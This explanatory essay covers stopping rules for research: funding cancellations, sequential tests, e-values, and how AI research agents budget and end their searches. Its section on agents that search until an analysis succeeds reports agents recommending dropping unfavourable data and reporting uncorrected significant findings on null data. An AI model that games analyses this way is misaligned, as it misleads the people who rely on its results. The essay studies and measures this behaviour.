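Many projects end for reasons that have little to do with their results. The US Advanced Technology Program, which shared the cost of risky industrial research, made 768 awards between 1990 and September 2004, and 77 of them ended early. Only 14% of those 77, or about 11 projects, ended for lack of technical progress, while 56% ended because of business changes, such as a new owner, a different strategy or a worse market.

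Some of those decisions were probably right, because a result can lose its value while the research is going well. A funder whose priorities change can also argue that the result has lost its value. It is hard to tell whether the results are really worth less or the project was stopped for an unrelated reason.

The US Department of Energy's decision to end 321 awards in October 2025 is a disputed example. The department said it had reviewed each award and that the projects did not adequately meet the country's energy needs, were not economically viable and would not give taxpayers a positive return. It put the savings at about $7.6 billion. It also said that 26% of the awards were made between the 2024 presidential election and the inauguration, and Energy Secretary Chris Wright complained that the previous administration had rushed many awards through without adequate documentation.

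An article in C3 News Magazine defends the decision as probably a "needed course correction". It argues that some of the awards subsidised fairly mature industries instead of research, and that such subsidies often put more money into failing projects to keep them alive or to please a member of Congress. On this view, the terminations corrected an escalation of commitment.

Critics replied that the department had chosen projects for political reasons, since the canceled awards were concentrated in states that had voted against President Trump. A small group of recipients sued, and a federal court later ruled the cancellations unconstitutional because the department had used how a state voted to decide which awards to end (Cummings, 2026). Clean Air Task Force's *The High Cost of Retreat* counts another 327 awards, worth $15 billion, that the department was considering ending.

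Some of the projects may still have deserved to end. The department's announcement gave no reasons for individual projects, so we can't tell from it which ones would have failed a review of their costs and prospects. But how a state voted is not evidence of whether a project there will work, so canceling projects on that basis will end good and bad ones alike.

The risk of such decisions also lowers the value of projects that have not yet started. In the earlier example, where a pilot costs 10 and may lead to a payoff of 250, the project is worth 35 if the backer will continue after good news. If there is a 25% chance that the backer will withdraw anyway, it is worth about 24. Uncertainty about funding can also harm projects that keep their funding. The GAO, the US Congress's audit office, found that an earlier Department of Energy review, which checked awards against a new administration's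 priorities, had delayed ARPA-E projects and made it hard for teams to keep staff.

Congress could cut ARPA-E's budget to zero in any year, so the agency has tried to protect its projects by setting aside the full cost of each one at the start. An award can still be cancelled, however, and the October 2025 terminations included awards from ARPA-E.

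## When a study has collected enough data

Stopping a study early because its results look good distorts those results. Stopping because a grant was cancelled need not, since the results played no part in the decision. A result usually counts as statistically significant if its p-value is below 0.05, meaning that if the treatment had no effect, a result at least this extreme would occur less than 5% of the time. That figure assumes one test on an amount of data fixed in advance. If a team tests repeatedly as data arrive and stops at the first significant result, a treatment with no effect has several chances to produce one, so the false positive rate rises above 5%.

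Armitage, McPherson and Rowe calculated the effect of repeated looks in 1969. With five equally spaced looks at the data, a useless treatment has about a 14% chance of passing at least once, and with ten looks about 19%. Five separate studies would give a 23% chance, but successive looks share most of their data, so each one adds less than the last. The chance still grows with every look, and a team that keeps testing indefinitely as it collects data is certain to get a significant result eventually. One remedy is a stricter threshold at every look. According to the James Lind Library's *Long overdue recognition of Klim McPherson’s 1974 article on sequential analysis*, McPherson showed that with ten looks, a threshold of 1.07% keeps the overall false positive rate at 5%.

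### Wald's sequential test

During the Second World War, the statistician Abraham Wald devised a test for data that arrive one observation at a time. It compares two hypotheses using the likelihood ratio, which is the probability of all the data so far under the second hypothesis divided by their probability under the first. Let $\alpha$ be the acceptable chance of choosing the second hypothesis when the first is true, and $\beta$ the acceptable chance of the opposite mistake. The team keeps collecting data while

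$$\frac{\beta}{1-\alpha} < \text{likelihood ratio} < \frac{1-\beta}{\alpha}.$$

The upper threshold works because any data that reach it are at least $(1-\beta)/\alpha$ times as probable under the second hypothesis as under the first. So if the test has probability $1-\beta$ of reaching the threshold when the second hypothesis is true, it has probability at most $\alpha$ of reaching it when the first is true. The same reasoning applies to the lower threshold.

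Suppose a new laboratory method succeeds either 40% of the time, like the existing one, or 60% of the time. Each success multiplies the likelihood ratio by 0.6/0.4 = 1.5, and each failure multiplies it by 2/3. With both error rates set at 5%, the thresholds are 19 and 1/19. Since $1.5^7$ is 17.1 and $1.5^8$ is 25.6, the team accepts the 60% rate when successes outnumber failures by eight. It accepts the 40% rate when failures outnumber successes by eight.

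If the true rate is either 40% or 60%, this test needs 37 trials on average, 43% fewer than the 65 or so needed by a test with a fixed number of trials. Wald and Jacob Wolfowitz proved in 1948 that no test with equally low error rates needs fewer observations on average when one of the two hypotheses is exactly true. The advantage shrinks if the true rate lies between the two, and at 50% the test needs 64 trials on average. A single run can last much longer, so a team using the test should also set a maximum number of trials.

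### Boundaries in clinical trials

In clinical trials, a committee usually examines the data a few times, in interim analyses, rather than after every patient. In 1977, Stuart Pocock proposed using the same strict significance threshold at every analysis. Two years later, Peter O'Brien and Thomas Fleming proposed a threshold that is extremely strict at first and close to 5% at the end. Both methods keep the overall rate of false positives at 5%.

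| Look | p-value needed to stop, Pocock | p-value needed to stop, O'Brien–Fleming |
|---|---|---|
| 1st | 0.016 | 0.000005 |
| 2nd | 0.016 | 0.0013 |
| 3rd | 0.016 | 0.008 |
| 4th | 0.016 | 0.023 |
| 5th | 0.016 | 0.041 |

Pocock's boundary ends more trials early, but a trial that runs to the end with a p-value of 0.03 fails when it would have passed under O'Brien and Fleming's rule.

Both methods fix the number and spacing of the looks. In 1983, Gordon Lan and David DeMets relaxed this requirement with alpha spending, in which the trial's designers decide how much of the 5% the committee may have used by the time any given fraction $t$ of the data is in. One common choice, which imitates O'Brien and Fleming's boundary, is

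$$\alpha(t) = 4 - 4\,\Phi\!\left(\frac{2.241}{\sqrt{t}}\right),$$

where $\Phi$ is again the cumulative distribution of the standard normal. It allows 0.3% by the halfway point and leaves 4.7% for later. The committee can add or move looks, as long as the results so far do not influence the timing.

#### An interim analysis in numbers

Suppose a trial plans to enrol 800 patients, with one interim look after 400. At that look, 122 of 200 patients on the new treatment have recovered, compared with 100 of 200 on the old one. The difference is 11 percentage points with a standard error of about 5, so the test statistic $z$ is 2.21 and the p-value is 0.027. A committee using the ordinary 5% threshold would stop, as would one using Pocock's threshold for two looks, which is 0.029. A committee using O'Brien and Fleming's threshold, which is 0.005 at the first look, would continue.

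That committee can estimate what continuing is likely to bring. Conditional power is the probability that the finished trial will be significant, given the data so far and an assumed treatment effect. If $\theta$ is the average final value of $z$ under that effect, and $c$ is the value needed at the end, then

$$\text{conditional power} = 1 - \Phi\!\left(\frac{c - z\sqrt{t} - \theta(1-t)}{\sqrt{1-t}}\right).$$

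Here $t$ is 0.5 and $c$ is 1.98. If the true effect is the 11 points observed so far, $\theta$ is 3.13 and conditional power is 95%.

Committees also use conditional power to stop trials that are unlikely to succeed, which they call stopping for futility. Suppose only 102 patients on the new treatment had recovered, for a difference of 1 point, in a trial designed to detect a difference of 10. If the true difference is 1 point, conditional power is below 1%. If it is 10 points, conditional power is still 28%. A rule to stop below 20% would therefore end the trial if the committee assumed a difference of 1 point, but not if it assumed 10. Both differences are consistent with the data, since the 95% confidence interval runs from −9 to 11 points. Conditional power also does not measure whether data from the remaining patients would be worth the cost, which depends on the decision the trial is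 meant to inform.

### Exaggerated benefits in stopped trials

A trial that stops early because of a good interim result has often stopped when chance has made the treatment look better than it is, which *Stopping randomized trials early for benefit* calls a "random high". In 2010, Dirk Bassler and colleagues compared 91 trials that had stopped early for benefit with 424 completed trials of the same questions. The stopped trials' relative risks were on average 0.71 times those of the completed trials. For example, if the completed trials found that a treatment cut deaths by 20%, the stopped ones would typically have found a cut of 43%. The gap was widest when the stopped trials had recorded fewer than 500 outcome events, such as deaths. *CONSORT 2025 explanation and elaboration*, a guideline for reporting trials, warns particularly about unplanned looks at the data after very few events.

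The main reply is that selection is expected to exaggerate estimates somewhat, and that the exaggeration is modest over all trials if the stopping boundary is strict. Suppose the treatment in the 800-patient trial really raises recovery by 10 points and the committee uses O'Brien and Fleming's boundary. The trial then has a 22% chance of stopping halfway, with an average estimate of 16.7 points. If it continues to the end, the average estimate is 9.1 points, because the trials with the best early results have already stopped. The average over all such trials, weighted by the number of patients, is 10.0 points, which equals the true effect.

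This agrees with a result of Schou and Marschner, cited in *A systematic survey of randomised trials that stopped early*, that pooled analyses are "essentially unbiased" when they include the stopped trials. But the strict boundary, while making early stops rarer, makes the exaggeration larger in each trial that does stop early. With Pocock's looser boundary, the same trial would stop early 44% of the time, with an average estimate of 14.5 points. A doctor reading a single stopped trial should therefore expect the true benefit to be smaller than the trial's estimate. A reviewer combining all the trials should still include the stopped ones.

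### Does the stopping rule affect the evidence?

All these corrections assume that what a result shows depends partly on when the team would have stopped, an assumption many statisticians reject. Suppose two teams each record nine successes and three failures, and both want to know whether the success rate is above 50%. The first team had planned 12 trials, so its p-value is 0.073. The second had planned to stop at the third failure, so its p-value is 0.033. Only the second result is significant at the 5% level, even though both teams have the same data.

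On the likelihood view, the evidence depends only on how probable each possible success rate $\theta$ makes the data. For both teams, that probability is proportional to $\theta^9(1-\theta)^3$, so both have the same evidence. Berger, Wolpert and colleagues (1988) defend this position in *The Likelihood Principle*, and most Bayesians accept it because Bayes' rule uses nothing else from the data. In the monthly example, eleven failures lower the probability of viability to 0.239 whether the team had planned to stop then or ran out of money.

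On the error-rate view, a result is good evidence only if the method that produced it would rarely have produced it by mistake. The philosopher Deborah Mayo defends this view in *Error statistics doesn’t blame for possible future crimes of QRPs (ii)* (2025; QRPs are questionable research practices). Ward Edwards, Harold Lindman and Leonard Savage argued in 1963 that stopping rules are irrelevant, but Mayo points out that they also conceded that a researcher who samples until the result is significant will eventually reject any exact hypothesis, even a true one.

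Berger and Wolpert object that a p-value then depends on what would have happened in circumstances that never arose, such as whether the researchers would have won a grant to continue. Mayo replies that only the plan they followed matters, and that a p-value of 0.02 honestly obtained from a planned sample of 100 stays 0.02 even if the researchers might have been tempted to cheat. This answers the charge of absurdity, but readers still have to find out what the plan was.

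Peter Armitage showed that Bayesians can face the same problem. Someone who starts with a uniform prior over effects and samples until the average is two standard errors from zero will always end with a 95% interval that excludes zero, even if zero is the truth. But a uniform prior gives zero probability to an effect of exactly zero. If the Bayesian instead puts half the prior probability on exactly zero and spreads the rest over other values, the chance of ever reaching odds of 20 to 1 against zero, when zero is the truth, is at most 1 in 20. This makes the dispute less important for someone who trusts the prior and is deciding only for themselves. A journal or regulator that judges many studies run by people with something to gain has more reason to insist on error rates.

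### Betting against a hypothesis

E-values give error rates that hold no matter when a study stops. *E-values as statistical evidence* (Chugg, Ramdas and Grünwald, 2026) explains them in terms of betting against the null hypothesis, which is usually that there is no effect. A bettor starts with £1 and may design any bet that would not be profitable on average if the null hypothesis were true. The e-value is the money the bettor has at the end, and a large amount is evidence against the null hypothesis.

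In the laboratory example, the null hypothesis is that the method succeeds 40% of the time. The bettor chooses a bet in which each success multiplies the money by 1.5 and each failure multiplies it by 2/3. If the rate is 40%, the average multiplier is 0.4 × 1.5 + 0.6 × 2/3 = 1, so the game is fair. The money always equals Wald's likelihood ratio. By Ville's inequality, the chance that the money ever reaches $1/\alpha$ in a fair game is at most $\alpha$. With $\alpha = 0.05$, the team can check after every trial and reject the 40% rate if the money reaches £20. That happens when successes outnumber failures by eight, and the chance of this ever happening is 3.9% if the rate is 40%.

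The team can stop for any reason and resume later. Another team can continue the bet with new data, even if it joined only because the first results looked promising. If the first team ended with £6 and the second multiplies its stake by five, the combined result is £30, which is enough to reject the null hypothesis.

The freedom to stop safely at any time with e-values usually requires stronger data than a single planned test does. A small e-value is generally not evidence for the null hypothesis, because the bettor may have bet badly. E-values also do not show when another observation is no longer worth its cost.

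### Automated hypothesis testing

An AI system that runs one test after another needs this kind of protection. *Automated Hypothesis Validation with Agentic Sequential Falsifications* (Huang, Jin and colleagues, 2025) presents POPPER, which tests a broad claim through its narrower implications. One AI agent proposes a test, and another carries it out and returns a p-value. POPPER converts each p-value to an e-value and multiplies the e-values. It stops when the product reaches $1/\alpha$ or when it has run the maximum number of tests.

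One of their examples is the claim that the gene ZAP70 regulates production of interleukin-2, an immune signal. Each test multiplies the running total by $e = 0.5/\sqrt{p}$, where $p$ is the test's p-value. The first test gave a p-value of 1, which halved the starting £1 to 0.5. The second gave 0.0088, which raised the total to 2.67. The third could not run, and the fourth gave 0.00047. The final total was 30.8, which matches the formula if the third test also counts as a p-value of 1. The conversion is strict, since a single p-value would have to be about 0.0006 to reach 20. In a comparison with nine biostatisticians and computational biologists, POPPER performed about as well in a tenth of the time.

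The guarantee holds only if every narrower null hypothesis is true whenever the broad one is, and POPPER relies on language models to check this. The second test, for instance, looked for a correlation between ZAP70 and interleukin-2 gene activity across tissues. Both genes are active in T cells, so differences in the number of T cells between tissues could produce a correlation even if ZAP70 had no effect on interleukin-2. In that case, more data would make the false conclusion that ZAP70 affects interleukin-2 look more certain.

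E-values also don't correct for trying many hypotheses. *The Look-Elsewhere Effect in Searches for New Physics* (2026) distinguishes looking for a signal in many places from looking at many times, since physicists may do both. Guo (2026), in *Evidence-Gated Research*, simulated an automated search that proposes changes to a model and adopts those that pass a test. Each test was valid at any stopping time, but across 500 proposals that offered no real improvement, the chance of adopting at least one was 99.9%.

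Guo's remedy divides the permitted error among the proposals, usually setting a higher threshold for later ones. In the main simulation, its most sensitive version made no false adoptions in 5,000 runs but found only 25% of the real improvements. Simply comparing averages in both test settings found 87% and was rarely wrong in this simulation, with a false discovery rate of 3.4%.

Guo also tested what happens when a search uses the same data to choose among 64 variants and to judge the winner. A variant that was no real improvement passed 3.8% of the time, compared with 0.05% when the variant was chosen before the data were examined. Judging the winner on fresh data lowered the rate to 0.06%.

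### Agents that search until an analysis succeeds

AI agents can try many analyses of the same data quickly, so analysts' time no longer limits searches for a significant result. *Learnings and Pitfalls from AI-Assisted A/B Experimentation at Scale* (2026) describes a company's agent that helps staff compare versions of a product in randomised tests. Some users asked it whether any seven-day period gave a significant result, and in several sessions the agent recommended tricks such as dropping unfavourable days. The company now audits completed sessions for such searches and for experiments that someone extended after seeing the results.

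In *Inference After Coding Agents*, Gunsilius, Van Dijcke and Wüthrich (2026) measured how often such searches produce false findings. They simulated 100 trials of an employment programme that had no effect on any of nine outcomes, each measured twice. They asked agents for one "compelling, defensible finding" and let them choose the outcome, participants and statistical model.

| Agent | Share of datasets with a reported p-value of 0.05 or less |
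|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 54% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 74% |
| GPT-6.1-Sol | 88% |
| GPT-6-Luna | 98% |

The request encouraged this, so the figures are not error rates for agents in general. On data from a well-known study of the minimum wage and fast-food jobs, Claude Sonnet 5.5 looked at about 30 results but declined to lead with the most significant one. Pressure to support a particular conclusion can also affect results less directly. In *AI Coding Agents in Social Science* (2026), researchers told two agents to choose the defensible result closest to a hypothesis. One agent accepted either of two estimates as support in 5 of 20 runs, compared with 1 without the instruction. Accepting either estimate gives a false hypothesis two chances to pass, even if each test is as strict as before.

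Agents often correct for the number of tests they have run, but this doesn't solve the problem. Gunsilius and colleagues found that GPT-6.1-Sol's count of its tests ranged from 12 to 1,252 over 200 runs on versions of the minimum-wage data with no real effect. In the simulated trials, agents never submitted the corrected p-value as their main finding.

Their own correction is possible because an agent, unlike a person, can repeat an analysis with no memory of the first attempt. They rerun the agent on random parts of the data and compare how often it chooses the same analysis when the result looks favourable and when it does not. On the minimum-wage data, GPT-6-Luna reported a p-value of 0.025. It chose the same analysis in 12.6% of reruns where that analysis looked at least as significant, and in 7.2% of the others. The model was therefore 1.72 times as likely to choose the analysis when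 the result looked favourable as it was overall, which raises the p-value to 0.043.

In the simulated trials, this correction cut GPT-6-Luna's rate of false findings from 98% to 5%, but it took 640 reruns per dataset. The correction also misses real effects. When Gunsilius and colleagues gave the programme a real 6.2-percentage-point effect on employment, the corrected test, with 240 reruns per dataset, gave a significant result 50% of the time. A single test of employment, chosen before anyone saw the data, did so 79% of the time and needed no reruns.

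## How AI research agents divide their effort

AI research agents can usually think of experiments faster than they can run them. In *Efficiency Matters in Autonomous Research*, Yang and Cao (2026) argue that tests have therefore replaced ideas as the scarce resource, especially when a test needs laboratory work, a prototype or a clinical study. They add that the gap between proposing hypotheses and confirming them is widening in most scientific disciplines, although it is small where an automatic check that uses few resources is enough.

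When new ideas are easy to find, it is better to give up on each one sooner. In the earlier example, a replacement took three months to find, and the best limit on each project was 8.0 months. If a replacement takes three days to find, the best limit falls to 1.6 months. This calculation assumes the replacements are as good as the projects they replace, so an agent with a large supply of ideas still needs a good way to choose among them.

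### Autoresearch

In the simplest design in wide use, the agent makes almost no choice about how to divide its effort. Andrej Karpathy, one of OpenAI's founding employees, released this design as autoresearch in March 2026. A person writes a page of instructions, and an AI coding agent edits the code that trains a small language model. Each training run lasts five minutes. If the model then predicts unseen text better than before, the agent keeps the change. Otherwise, it restores the previous version and tries something else. Karpathy (2026), in *autoresearch*, expects about 12 experiments an hour, or 100 in a night.

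Kahn (2026) reports in the *Fortune* article "The Karpathy Loop" that Karpathy's agent ran 700 experiments in two days and found 20 improvements, or one for every 35 experiments. Karpathy applied all 20 to a larger model, which then trained 11% faster. The test on the larger model matters because a loop that keeps any change with a better score will also keep some that scored better by chance.

The five-minute limit applies to each experiment, but accounts differ on whether the loop as a whole has a limit. According to Kahn, the instructions include a criterion for when the agent should stop and report its results. But Verdent, a company that sells AI coding tools, quotes instructions to "NEVER STOP" and to "continue working indefinitely until you are manually stopped". Verdent's quotation is better evidence than Kahn's summary, and it fits the aim that Karpathy announced, which VentureBeat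 quotes as progress "indefinitely and without any of your own involvement".

*Search Discipline for Long-Horizon Research Agents* (2026) reports that agents tended to settle on the first explanation that looked defensible and write their report after one shallow pass. It describes an outside program that prevented them from finishing. In one run, the extra searching still ended with the original baseline as the answer.

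Autoresearch can't accept a change that makes the model slightly worse now but makes a much better change possible later. The team that looked only one month ahead never built its apparatus for the same reason. *Long-Horizon Autonomous Architecture Research with a Language-Model Agent* (2026) reports that a similar keep-or-discard rule affected which hypotheses its agent tried. Autoresearch also runs every experiment on the current best version, so it never explores a rival direction.

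### One budget for planning and testing

*PrimeScientist* (Yu, Bai and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that keeps several research directions open at once. One AI agent writes research plans and arranges them in a tree, where each new plan modifies the one above it. A second agent carries out one plan at a time, from writing the code to analysing the results, and receives a score between 0 and 1. At each step, the system either runs an untested plan or asks the first agent for up to three variations on a tested one. Both agents share one budget of tokens, the small units of text that language models read and write, so planning leaves fewer tokens for experiments.

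The system works down from the top of the tree, choosing at random among the branches at each level. The probability of choosing branch $v$ is proportional to

$$w(v) = \begin{cases} Q(v)^{\alpha} & \text{if } v \text{ has been tested,} \\ \left(Q(u)\sqrt{P(v)}\right)^{\alpha} & \text{if it has not,} \end{cases} \qquad \alpha = \min\left(\frac{1}{r},\, 10\right).$$

Here $Q(v)$ is the average score on that branch, $Q(u)$ is the average score on the branch above it, $P(v)$ is the planning agent's estimate, from 0 to 1, of how good the untested plan is, and $r$ is the fraction of the budget that remains.

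Suppose a plan scored 0.5 and a variation on it scored 0.6, for an average of 0.55. The planning agent has also written a second variation, still untested, and rates it 0.64. The first variation then competes with a value of 0.6 against the second, which has a value of 0.55 × 0.8 = 0.44.

| Budget left | $\alpha$ | Chance of developing the tested variation | Chance of running the untested one |
|---|---|---|---|
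| 90% | 1.1 | 59% | 41% |
| 50% | 2 | 65% | 35% |
| 20% | 5 | 83% | 17% |
| 10% or less | 10 | 96% | 4% |

The narrowing makes sense because, as the budget runs down, the agent has fewer chances to use what it learns. But unlike an upper-confidence rule, the formula adds no bonus for uncertainty, so a branch tested once and a branch tested ten times get the same weight if their averages are equal.

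PrimeScientist also prunes any variation that scores more than 0.05 below the average of the branch above it. The system never selects that variation again and leaves its score out of the average. In the example, a score of 0.49 would eliminate the second variation after a single attempt, and with it any better plan that might have been developed from it.

Yu and colleagues compared PrimeScientist with an autoresearch-style loop on 12 tasks that ask an agent to rediscover published findings about AI. Each method had 1.5 million tokens per task. PrimeScientist's average score was 0.774, 10.3% higher than the loop's 0.702. It made an average of 13.3 attempts per task, 50.6% fewer than the loop's 27.0.

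PrimeScientist saves on experiments rather than tokens. On a separate set of programming tasks, it used 38% of its tokens for planning. That much planning is worthwhile when each attempt involves an experiment that takes substantial resources, but not when tests take almost none.

The improvement in quality is less certain. Each score comes from a single search, and PrimeScientist did worse than the loop on four of the 12 tasks. One task supplied about two-thirds of the total gain, and without it PrimeScientist averages 0.753 and the loop 0.727. The loop also reached a separate limit of 30 attempts on four tasks, so it may not have used all its tokens on them. When Yu and colleagues ran three searches per method on six programming tasks, both methods averaged 0.436, and PrimeScientist made 24% fewer attempts.

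They also tested the selection formula by itself, with a smaller model. Letting $\alpha$ rise as the budget ran down gave an average score of 0.537, compared with 0.502, 0.452 and 0.507 when $\alpha$ was fixed at 0, 3 and 10. Chance probably explains some of these differences, because each fixed version ran only twice per task and it seems unlikely that the middle value is truly worse than both extremes.

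Planning, like any other computation, is worthwhile only if it improves the result enough to justify the tokens it uses. One round uses 100,000 to 300,000 tokens. On a task that involved speeding up a data store, PrimeScientist scored 0.42 and the loop scored 0.52 when each had 250,000 tokens. With a million tokens each, PrimeScientist scored 0.57 and the loop scored 0.54.

### Speed and final quality

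Yang and Cao measured effort in evaluations instead of tokens. They compared four ways of organising a search on 12 programming tasks, with the same language model proposing every change. Hill climbing improves many solutions separately. Beam search expands the best current solutions and discards the rest. Tree search can return to promising earlier versions, and evolutionary search maintains a varied population and picks solutions from it to modify. Yang and Cao gave each method 500 evaluations per task and repeated every search three times.

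They measure final quality by the best score after all $N$ evaluations. Their measure of efficiency is the average, over the whole run, of the best score so far:

$$\bar{R} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{n=1}^{N} R(n), \qquad R(n) = \text{best score in the first } n \text{ evaluations}.$$

Suppose one search rises from 0.5 to 0.8 after 50 evaluations and then stalls, while another stays at 0.5 until it jumps to 0.9 after 400. The second ends with the better result, but the first is more efficient, scoring 0.77 against 0.58. This efficiency score equals the result a laboratory should expect if its funding is equally likely to end after any of the 500 evaluations. For a laboratory that is sure of its full budget, final quality is the better measure.

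No method was the most efficient on every task. Beam search often made the fastest early progress, but tree search and evolutionary search frequently caught up with or overtook it. Evolutionary search did best on tasks where many changes crashed the program, because a varied population survives a run of bad changes. On an encryption task, hill climbing ended with the best program, but beam search was more efficient.

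Since nobody knows in advance which method will suit a task, Yang and Cao built a system called fluid that moves effort among up to 64 parallel hill climbs during the run. It uses a bandit rule, and the next evaluation goes to the available climb with the highest value of

$$U_k = \rho_k + q_k + \frac{1}{2}\sqrt{\frac{\ln(n+1)}{n_k+1}}.$$

Here $\rho_k$ is the share of climb $k$'s last five evaluations that improved it, $q_k$ is its best score as a fraction of the best score in any climb, and $n_k$ is the number of the $n$ evaluations so far that went to it. In one example, after 200 evaluations, a climb holds the best solution but has not improved in the last five of its 24 evaluations. Its value is 0 + 1 + 0.23 = 1.23. Another climb has had 15 evaluations, has reached 80% of the best score and improved in two of its last five. Its value is 0.4 + 0.8 + 0.29 = 1.49, so the system runs it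 next. The system also restarts climbs that keep crashing or stop improving, sometimes from a good solution that another climb found.

Fluid's efficiency averaged 0.780 relative to the best score any method reached on each task. Beam search, the best of the four fixed methods, averaged 0.718. Choosing the most efficient fixed method for each task would have achieved 0.784, but this requires knowing beforehand which method that is. Fluid's advantage may be smaller on new tasks, because Yang and Cao chose several of its features after seeing how the fixed methods performed on these 12 tasks.

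### Agents stuck on one idea

Moving effort among parallel searches helps only if the searches differ. In *Fork-and-Flush*, Cai, Ziakas and colleagues (2026) ran the same agent eight times on one programming problem, and its best scores levelled off at values from 68.3 to 100. They then had a language model judge how similar the solutions were, and found that most runs had spent their time refining one kind of solution, which they call an idea basin. Additional attempts in a long run of this sort add little because they share one approach, as in the earlier portfolio.

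Their remedy starts with four agents and keeps the one with the best score. After a third of the budget, and again after two-thirds, the system gives copies of the leading agent's files to four agents with no memory of the earlier conversation, lets them work for a while and continues with the best. Each agent uses about 6% of the budget before the system chooses, so the nine agents discarded over the three rounds use about 54%.

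The method's benefits outweighed its drawbacks on most of the 13 tasks. On a scale from 0 for the worst run on a task to 1 for the best, it averaged 0.78, compared with 0.47 for a single long run and 0.54 for the best of four shorter independent runs. In a test on 11 of the tasks, clearing the conversation and making copies together scored 0.71, while clearing alone scored 0.55 and copying alone scored 0.57. Telling an agent to try a different approach made no measurable difference to its chance of being the best of the four.

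These averages make the typical gain look larger than it was. Scores are scaled to each task's range of results, so a rise from 26.9 to 27.0 on one task can count as much as a rise from 23.7 to 57.5 on another. Cai and colleagues also set most budgets at the point where single runs had levelled off, which is where changing direction can help most.

At first they planned to make the copies only when progress stalled, but in 15 of 25 trial runs the budget ran out before the system detected a stall. Tiny improvements kept restarting the waiting period, and the amount of budget each step used varied about sixfold between runs of the same task. A longer waiting period would have avoided false alarms but left too little of the budget for a new direction, so they switched to a fixed timetable. Anyone who wants an agent to stop when it stops improving will face the same difficulties.

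#### Successive halving

Fork-and-Flush cuts four candidates to one in a single step, whereas successive halving, which Zohar Karnin, Tomer Koren and Oren Somekh analysed in 2013, drops half of the candidates in each round. Suppose a laboratory has 16 ideas and 64 hours of computing time. It gives each idea one hour and drops the worse half. The remaining eight get two more hours each, the best four of those get four more, and the best two get eight more. Every round uses 16 hours, and the winner receives 15 hours in total, compared with four if the laboratory had divided the time equally.

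Successive halving is simple and needs no estimate of how likely each idea is to succeed, but it favours ideas that show results early. An idea that needs three hours to show promise would probably be dropped after the first hour. Hyperband, a later method, reduces this risk by repeating the procedure with different numbers of starting ideas, so that in some runs each idea gets a longer first trial. Successive halving always produces a winner, however poor, so somebody still has to decide whether it is worth pursuing.

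### Agents that choose their next computation

The methods described so far follow a formula or a timetable. In *Thinking Before Thinking*, Dahal, Bakhtin and colleagues (2026) instead use a language model as a controller. It reviews what the work has established, lists possible next steps, and judges which is worth doing with the remaining budget. It then either assigns that step to other AI agents or stops and submits an answer. The controller lists the steps without access to the budget, so that it won't dismiss a resource-intensive idea too early.

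This resembles Russell and Wefald's rule of choosing the computation with the highest net value, except that the controller makes a judgement in words instead of calculating. Dahal and colleagues compared the controller with a simpler agent that had the same helpers and chose each action in one step. With the largest budgets, the controller did better in all 12 combinations of three models and four benchmarks, by about 4 percentage points on average.

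Whether the controller beat the simpler agent depended on the budget. On ProgramBench, where agents rebuild a program from its documentation and behaviour, the controller scored 56.6% and the simpler agent 62.7% when both used Claude Opus 4.8 and could make 400 model calls. With 1,200 calls, the controller led 67.2% to 65.3%.

With GPT-5.5 and a budget of 1,200 calls, the controller scored 71.5% and the simpler agent scored 63.7%. The simpler agent stopped after using about 18% of its calls, while the controller used at least 89%. The controller therefore made at least 850 more calls to gain 7.8 percentage points. Whether that was worthwhile depends on the cost of a call and the value of a point. A benchmark that reports only the score leaves out this difference in calls, which favours the agent that makes more of them.

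To stop at the right time, an agent also has to recognise a good result. When Gemini 3.1 Pro wrote mathematical proofs, the helpers' own confidence ranked a correct proof above an incorrect one only 55% of the time, counting ties as half, while the controller's verdicts did so 88% of the time. The difference was smaller with the other two models.

### What ends a run

Users have adapted autoresearch's instructions in several ways. *Agentic-imodels* (2026) describes a program that replies "Continue." whenever the agent stops, until the user has seen enough. *From Clinical Intent to Clinical Model* (2026) keeps much of Karpathy's wording but sets a maximum number of rounds. The agent in *EnvOpt* (2026) may finish when it has run out of ideas, though its instructions also tell it not to stop early.

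| System | What normally ends a run |
|---|---|
| Autoresearch | A person |
| Agentic-imodels | A person, typically after 50 to 200 rounds |
| From Clinical Intent to Clinical Model | A fixed number of rounds |
| EnvOpt | The agent runs out of ideas or money |
| PrimeScientist | A token budget or a limit on attempts |
| Fluid | 500 evaluations |
| Fork-and-Flush | A spending budget |
| Agentic meta-reasoning (Dahal and colleagues) | The controller stops, or the model calls run out |

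Most of these limits are budgets rather than stopping rules. Fork-and-Flush doesn't tell its agents the budget, only to keep working. PrimeScientist's formal description lists stopping as an available action, but its algorithm continues until the budget is used up. That is correct given how Yu and colleagues define success, because they value a run by its best score, which another attempt can never lower, and give no value to unused tokens. An agent has a reason to stop early only if its objective subtracts the cost of each attempt from the value of the result, as Xie and colleagues did for Bayesian optimization.

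The benchmarks also tend to count one resource and ignore the rest, so a method that looks efficient may use a lot of a resource that isn't counted. PrimeScientist's budget covers tokens but not computing time for experiments, while Yang and Cao's covers evaluations but not the tokens used to propose them. In Fork-and-Flush, an agent's own programs can run for up to two days without using any of the budget.

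Nearly all the tasks have an automatic score and an answer that somebody has already shown to be possible. This makes them easy to grade, but it leaves out cases where the best decision is to abandon the question. One programming task comes close to such a case, giving no credit for a game-playing model with less than 95% accuracy. With the smaller language model, neither PrimeScientist nor the loop reached that level in any of three searches. PrimeScientist made an average of 12 attempts and the loop made 22, but an agent that quit after two would also have scored zero.

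In all these experiments, people also set a separate budget for each task before the agents started, so no agent had to decide which question deserved more. When Yu and colleagues raised the budget from 250,000 tokens to a million, PrimeScientist's score fell from 0.30 to 0.27 on one task and rose from 0.02 to 0.20 on another. A funder who applied the equal-returns rule would at least consider moving tokens from the first task to the second, although scores on the second vary widely between runs.

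## Whether AI agents stop when their evidence says they should

An agent that is free to stop may go on too long because it misreads its results, or it may read them correctly and carry on anyway. Zhang, Wan and colleagues (2026), in *Judged Useless, Queried Anyway*, distinguished these two cases by giving AI agents a search tool that failed under controlled conditions.

### A search tool that stops working

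Each question required facts from two of ten short paragraphs, which the agent could search with a tool. The agent had eight actions, including its final answer. When the tool failed, it returned a paragraph from an unrelated question. In some runs the tool always failed. In others it never failed, recovered after one, two or three failures, or worked for the first two results and then failed. Because the runs varied, an agent could not do well by always giving up or by never giving up.

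After each result, Zhang and colleagues copied the conversation and asked the copy whether the result had been useful. The agent never saw this question, so it could not affect the agent's next action. When the tool failed throughout, every model whose judgements they recorded called the results useless 97–100% of the time. When these models first found a relevant paragraph, all but Qwen2.5-7B called it useful at least 77% of the time. Qwen2.5-7B did so 57% of the time.

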